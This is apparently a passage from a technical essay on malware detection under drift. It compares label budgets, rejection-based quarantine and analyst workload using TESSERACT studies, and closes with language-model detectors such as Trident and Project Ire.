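Retraining on the rejected apps lowered AUT in three of the four settings. With Drebin's features, the agent almost stopped rejecting apps, so it received only five or six new labels a month. When a detector becomes overconfident in this way, it receives fewer of the labels that could correct it.

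In the last version, uncertainty sampling supplied extra labels whenever the agent rejected fewer than 400 apps. AUT then rose sharply with Drebin's features but fell on Hypercube with Ramda features, probably because the agent's monthly labels dropped from 947 to 400. A company that uses its quarantine as the labelling queue should fix the number of labels in advance and, when the quarantine holds too few apps, take the rest from outside it.

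Learning to reject and classify together does not seem to have helped much. McFadden and colleagues also trained the agent without a reject action, then added uncertainty sampling and a separate monthly rejection quota. With Drebin's features, 400 labels a month and 50 rejections, this version had an AUT of 0.80 on Hypercube and 0.76 on the older apps, slightly above the combined policy's 0.79 and 0.74. With Ramda features and 400 rejections, it had 0.58 and 0.66, slightly below the combined policy's 0.59 and 0.67. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. On the older apps with Drebin's features, the best ordinary classifier beat both versions, reaching 0.82 with 400 labels a month and no rejection.

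## What labels and quarantine cost for the gain

Labelling apps for retraining and examining quarantined apps both draw on the same analysts' time. To compare these two uses, TESSERACT, the framework for testing malware classifiers over time, records the AUT of F1 for each defence, the number of apps people label for retraining and the number the detector quarantines.

### Two comparisons on Android apps

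In the 2019 study, Pendlebury and colleagues trained Drebin and MaMaDroid on apps from 2014 and tested them on 71,988 apps from 2015 and 2016. For active learning, they used uncertainty sampling to pick a fixed share of each month's apps, then retrained. For rejection, they did not retrain, and they set the threshold at the third quartile of the probabilities assigned to wrong predictions, so that about three-quarters of such errors would fall below it.

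They also repeated every run with a "tuned" training set, in which they set the share of malware to maximise F1 on held-out training apps. Without updates, the tuned share was 25% for Drebin and 50% for MaMaDroid. The table gives the AUT over 24 months, with the number of rejected apps in brackets.

| Defence | Apps labelled | Drebin | Drebin, tuned | MaMaDroid | MaMaDroid, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
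| No update | 0 | 0.577 | 0.622 | 0.317 | 0.527 |
| Label 1% | 709 | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.456 | 0.589 |
| Label 2.5% | 1,788 | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.509 | 0.667 |
| Label 5% | 3,589 | 0.782 | 0.784 | 0.615 | 0.680 |
| Label 7.5% | 5,387 | 0.793 | 0.801 | 0.641 | 0.714 |
| Label 10% | 7,189 | 0.796 | 0.802 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| Label 25% | 17,989 | 0.821 | 0.823 | 0.674 | 0.732 |
| Label 50% | 35,988 | 0.817 | 0.828 | 0.679 | 0.741 |
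| Full relabelling | 71,988 | 0.818 | 0.830 | 0.679 | 0.736 |
| Rejection | 0 | 0.717 (10,283) | 0.704 (10,576) | 0.280 (3,595) | 0.683 (24,390) |

Rejection helped Drebin about as much as labelling 1% of apps did, but it sent analysts more than 14 times as many apps. Rejection made MaMaDroid worse, presumably because the threshold removed many of its few correct detections. After tuning, rejection raised MaMaDroid's score from 0.527 to 0.683 but quarantined a third of all apps. Tuning can also replace many labels, since tuned MaMaDroid with 3,589 labels matched the untuned version with all 71,988.

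Kan and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2024 on 201,490 test apps from 2015 to 2018. They replaced MaMaDroid with the neural network DeepDrebin and rejected apps with the single-split version of Transcendent. These scores cover 48 months:

| Defence | Apps labelled | Drebin | Drebin, tuned | DeepDrebin | DeepDrebin, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0 | 0.496 | 0.505 | 0.489 | 0.534 |
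| Label 1% | 1,993 | 0.632 | 0.655 | 0.651 | 0.657 |
| Label 5% | 10,052 | 0.698 | 0.722 | 0.713 | 0.735 |
| Label 10% | 20,127 | 0.705 | 0.738 | 0.753 | 0.764 |
| Label 25% | 50,355 | 0.763 | 0.789 | 0.793 | 0.801 |
| Full relabelling | 201,490 | 0.794 | 0.802 | 0.819 | 0.838 |
| Rejection | 0 | 0.537 (29,391) | 0.558 (10,891) | 0.613 (35,127) | 0.635 (19,695) |

Here labelling 1% of apps beat rejection in every column. Tuning rejection still cut Drebin's quarantine by almost two-thirds and slightly raised its score.

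Rejection looks better over the first 24 months, when tuned DeepDrebin scored 0.804 with rejection and 0.791 with 25% of apps labelled. Kan and colleagues add that rejection achieved this while quarantining fewer apps than active learning labelled, but the counts they compare, 19,695 and 50,355, are totals for all 48 months. Rejection also lost its advantage later. The two published AUTs imply that from month 24 to month 48, F1 averaged about 0.47 with rejection and 0.81 with labelling. With neither defence it averaged 0.41.

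The rejection results also seem to depend heavily on the set-up. On a very similar sample, Barbero and colleagues reported an AUT of 0.762 for Drebin with the same single-split method, compared with 0.537 here. They rejected about 26 apps a day instead of 20, and the two teams may have used different features and thresholds. Still, the gap is larger than most of the differences in the table, so the table's rejection row deserves less trust than its labelling rows.

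### What the next thousand labels buy

The gain per label falls steeply as more apps are labelled. The next table shows each increase in the untuned 48-month scores divided by the number of extra labels it took, where one point is 0.01 of AUT. The last column converts the total number of labels into days of work at 80 apps a day, a rate that both TESSERACT studies cite.

| Increase in labelling | Extra labels | Drebin, points per 1,000 | DeepDrebin, points per 1,000 | Total days of work |
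|---|---|---|---|---|
| None to 1% | 1,993 | 6.8 | 8.1 | 25 |
| 1% to 5% | 8,059 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 126 |
| 5% to 10% | 10,075 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 252 |
| 10% to 25% | 30,228 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 629 |
| 25% to all | 151,135 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2,519 |

The first 1% of labels gave almost half of the gain from full relabelling (46% for Drebin and 49% for DeepDrebin). Drebin's apparent recovery between 10% and 25% is probably due to chance.

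In the 2019 study, Drebin's first 709 labels raised AUT by 18.5 points per thousand, and labels beyond 25% added nothing. This rate makes labels look nearly three times as effective as in the longer test because AUT is an average over months, and a two-year test has fewer months to label. Drebin gained 13.1 points from 30 labels a month in the 2019 study and 13.6 points from 42 a month in the longer test. A monthly rate is therefore the better unit for comparing studies.

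How far down the table a company should go depends on what accuracy is worth to it. Huang and Pinson (2025), in *How to Purchase Labels?*, propose buying a label for a predictive model if the expected improvement is worth at least the label's price. At £5 a label, each point added to Drebin's four-year average costs about £730 in the first step, £6,100 in the second and £240,000 in the last. Most companies would surely gain more by spending £240,000 on better features or a different classifier.

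Applying the rule requires estimating the gain before labelling, and these curves come from one archive of Android apps. A company could estimate its own curve by replaying past months with different budgets, if it has already labelled enough apps.

### How many apps analysts can review

At 80 apps a day, reviewing Drebin's 29,391 rejections would take 367 days, and reviewing DeepDrebin's 35,127 would take 439. Tuning reduces these to 136 and 246 days. In the 2019 study, reviewing tuned MaMaDroid's quarantine would take 305 days, compared with 9 days for a 1% label budget. Relabelling every app in the 48-month test would take 2,519 days, but the test lasted only 1,461, so a company would have to review 138 apps a day to keep up.

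Pendlebury, Barbero and their colleagues describe 80 labels a day as an estimate of what an average company can manage. The figure comes from *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2015), which simulated different review budgets and found that the benefit of further reviews began to diminish at around 80 a day. The study did not measure any company's capacity, so the days in the table illustrate the workload but do not show whether a particular company could manage it.

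Their experiment used 1.1 million program files submitted to VirusTotal between January 2012 and June 2014. The system retrained every week, and the simulated reviewers gave the verdicts that antivirus engines reached at least eight months after a file first appeared. With thresholds that let 0.5% of harmless files be flagged as malware, the system detected 72% of malware without reviewers, 77% with ten reviews a day and 89% with 80. On average, the first ten daily reviews each added half a percentage point to the detection rate, and the next 70 each added about a sixth of a point.

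These numbers come from research samples much smaller than a real stream. Miller and colleagues mention that the antivirus company McAfee received over 300,000 files a day. As they expect, a training set for such a stream would probably need more labels, but the number may not grow in proportion to the stream because many files are variants of one another. A quarantine does grow in proportion if the rejection rate stays the same. Drebin's rate of 14.6% would send almost 44,000 of McAfee's files to analysts every day. Barbero and colleagues' 26 rejections a day look manageable mainly because their sample contained so few apps.

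### Counting the quarantined apps

Scoring in the tables also differs between labelling and rejection. Scores for labelling cover every test app and use the detector's original verdict, even for apps that analysts then examined. Scores for rejection exclude the quarantined apps, although someone still has to decide what happens to them.

Suppose a month has 1,000 apps, 100 of them malicious. The detector catches 50, misses 50 and raises 20 false alarms. With a reject option, it quarantines 150 apps. Of these, 30 are malicious, and it would have caught 5 of them without that option. The other 120 are harmless, and it would have flagged 10 of them. The F1 score depends on what happens to the 150 quarantined apps.

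| Treatment of the 150 apps | Malware caught | False alarms | Malware missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reject option | 50 | 20 | 50 | 0.59 |
| Left out of the score | 45 | 10 | 25 | 0.72 |
| Reviewers are always right | 75 | 10 | 25 | 0.81 |
| Reviewers catch 90% of malware and wrongly flag 5% of harmless apps | 72 | 16 | 28 | 0.77 |
| Nobody reviews them and users get them anyway | 45 | 10 | 55 | 0.58 |

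The first two scores are close to Drebin's 0.577 and 0.717 in the 2019 study. The published figure for rejection would be too low if competent reviewers checked the quarantined apps. If there were no reviewers and the apps were simply released, the improvement would disappear, because releasing them amounts to classifying them all as harmless.

Active learning deserves similar credit, since an analyst who labels an app for retraining has also decided what to do with it. A fair comparison would give each defence the same number of reviews and score every final verdict, which neither TESSERACT study does. In 2019, Drebin scored 0.782 with 3,589 labels and 0.717 with 10,283 rejections, but perfect reviews of the rejected apps could well reverse that order. Training on the labels from those reviews would also improve performance in later months, which a reject option alone never does.

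### Delays and sudden surges

None of these scores includes the time an app spends in quarantine. If the operator blocks the app meanwhile, users wait for something that is probably harmless, and if the operator allows it, malware may spread. Averages also don't show how long a queue can last after a surge. Suppose 60 apps a day normally enter quarantine and analysts can review 80. A new malware campaign then raises the number to 200 a day for ten days. By the end, 1,200 apps are waiting, and one that arrives then will wait 15 days. Once arrivals return to normal, the analysts have only 20 reviews a day to spare, so they need another 60 days to clear the backlog. If 75 apps a day normally arrived, clearing it would take 240 days.

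Such surges do happen. Transcendent quarantined more files in the month when unfamiliar Windows malware appeared. An attacker might also cause one by submitting many unusual files, hoping that the operator will release some without review or that analysts will overlook the ones that matter.

Operators should therefore decide before a surge what happens when the quarantine is full. They can limit each source's share of the queue, group near-identical files so that one review covers the whole group, and start with the files that could do the most harm. Some rejected inputs may not need an expert. In an example from Barbero and colleagues, a website that looks for fake accounts could ask for proof of identity when its classifier confidently flags an account, but only for a CAPTCHA, a quick test that the user is human, when the flag is rejected as too uncertain.

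### Wrong labels and labels that change

Miller and colleagues also simulated imperfect reviewers, who recognised 90% of malware and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless files. With 80 reviews a day, these errors lowered detection from 89% to 82%, removing 7 of the 17 percentage points that perfect reviewers had added.

Part of that loss may come from how the system weighted the labels. It gave a reviewer's "harmless" label ten times the usual weight in training, because a few reviews would otherwise have had little effect among so many antivirus labels. Wrong "harmless" labels got the same extra weight. The simulated mistakes were random, but real analysts probably make most of theirs on malware built to look harmless, so a second opinion on such files may be more useful than one on a random sample.

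Antivirus verdicts also change. Among files that VirusTotal scanned more than once, 29.6% gained at least five detections between the first and last scan, while only 0.25% lost that many. A file that looked harmless in its first week is often malware that nobody had recognised yet.

Both TESSERACT studies treat their labels as correct, on the grounds that verdicts settle after about a year. Using settled verdicts makes the test scores more reliable, but it also means the monthly retraining used verdicts nobody would have had at the time. Miller and colleagues measured this effect without any reviewers and found 91% detection when training on settled verdicts, compared with 72% when training on the verdicts available on the day.

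The problem is worst for full relabelling. A small team of careful analysts might judge 42 apps a month correctly, but few companies would examine all 4,200 by hand, so most of those labels would have to come from early antivirus scans. The 0.794 that Drebin reached with full relabelling is therefore probably higher than a company could achieve, and the first 1% of labels may provide more than 46% of the achievable gain.

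Updating old labels could improve detection with less analyst work than labelling new files. In another simulation, Miller and colleagues corrected every training label a fixed time after the file first appeared. At a 1% false alarm rate, detection rose from 76% to 80% when the correction came after four weeks, and to 84% after one week. Real rescans would help less, because some malware stays unrecognised for longer than that. But rescanning takes hardly any analyst time, so it makes sense to try it before increasing the label budget.

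### Language models in place of experts

Large language models might do some of this work. Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026), in *Trident*, built a malware detector that needed no new labels for a year. It works from sandbox reports, which record what a program does when it runs on an isolated machine:

1. The language model Gemini 3 Pro reads the report on each malicious training file and writes rules that describe its suspicious behaviour.
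2. The system discards faulty rules, including any that match a harmless training file. This left 8,648 of 13,998 rules.
3. It groups rules that describe similar behaviour. A new file counts as malicious if it matches more than six groups, harmless if it matches none, and uncertain otherwise.
4. The final verdict is a majority vote between the rules, an ordinary classifier that examines the file without running it, and the language model's own reading of the report.

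Checking the rules matters because the model alone raises too many false alarms. It detected 96% of malware but flagged 8.8% of harmless files. In a stream with 10% malware, only about 55% of its alarms would be correct. For example, it flagged a harmless program that changed the computer's proxy settings. A rule for that behaviour matched 158 of the 7,006 harmless training files, so the system discarded the rule.

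Saul and colleagues trained Trident on Windows files from September 2019 and earlier, then tested it on files from the next twelve months. Its average F1 was 0.982. The ordinary classifier scored 0.966 without updates and 0.978 when retrained each month with labels for a random 1% of the previous month's files. Trident raised false alarms on 0.03% of harmless files, compared with 0.08% for the retrained classifier.

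The saving in labels was small, however. One per cent of the later files comes to fewer than 800 labels over the year, while Trident still needed 11,313 labelled files to start with. It also needs a sandbox report for every file, which can take five minutes or more to produce. Trident's advantage seems to come from malicious behaviour changing more slowly than the features of the file itself. In the last test month, the rules, with the language model deciding uncertain cases, missed 3% of malware from families in the training data, while the ordinary classifier missed 15%.

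These old files could have been in the language model's training data. Saul and colleagues therefore wrote new rules from 4,307 malicious files that first appeared in 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff, and tested them on 589 others. The rules caught 93.9%, almost the same as before. This makes memorisation an unlikely explanation, but the check included no new harmless files and did not test how well the rules work over time.

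A year is also short compared with the four-year tests above. *ADAPT* (2025), a malware detector that trains on pseudo-labels instead of language-model rules, can delay the effects of drift, but according to the paper, labelled data may eventually become necessary. Adding active learning improved its results modestly.

Quarantined files are harder for a language model to classify, because the easy files are never quarantined. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes an agent that reverse-engineers a program and decides whether it is malicious. On public Windows drivers, 98% of the files it flagged were malicious, and it caught 83% of the malicious ones. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports a second test, on about 4,000 files that automated systems had failed to classify and that were waiting for expert review. In that test, 89% of the files it flagged were malicious,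 but it caught only 26% of the malware and flagged 4% of the harmless files.

Those rates imply that a little over half of the 4,000 files were malicious. The agent would have flagged about 650, and roughly half of the files it did not flag would have been malware. Experts could have skipped the flagged files, about a sixth of the queue, but would still have had to examine the rest. In the earlier example, where only 30 of the 150 quarantined apps were malicious, the same rates would mean that only 62% of the agent's alarms were correct. Models have improved a great deal since that test in 2025, so a current agent might do much better, but a company should test it on its own rejected files rather than on a public collection.

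Language models have replaced human labels fairly well in at least one difficult task outside security. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, trained classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Crowdworkers labelled 3,800 training comments for $316, and GPT-5.2 labelled the whole pool of 25,974 for $28. Training on the larger set raised F1, averaged over the two classes, by 2.4 to 4.5 points for three of the four networks and lowered it by 2.2 points for the fourth. With equal numbers of labels, the two sources gave similar results for most of the networks. Much of the benefit therefore came from being able to afford more labels.

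Classifiers trained on a language model's labels would work less well with a reject option. Between 2% and 14% of errors had a confidence above 0.9 when the classifiers were trained on human labels, compared with 11% to 30% for GPT-5.2's labels and 21% to 39% for Qwen3.5's. A threshold of 0.9 would therefore send a smaller share of the errors to a reviewer if the labels came from either model. The test comments came from the same period as the training comments, so the study doesn't show how classifiers trained on either kind of label perform under drift. Malware is also harder to label than text, since an analyst can't judge a program just by reading it.

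Experts may be more useful guiding language models than labelling large numbers of inputs. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) used a small amount of expert input to help language models revise a codebook, the written instructions for a labelling task. The revised codebook outperformed one that experts had written by hand. The paper recommends having experts focus on difficult cases and warns that editing or checking the instructions directly may not be the best use of their time.
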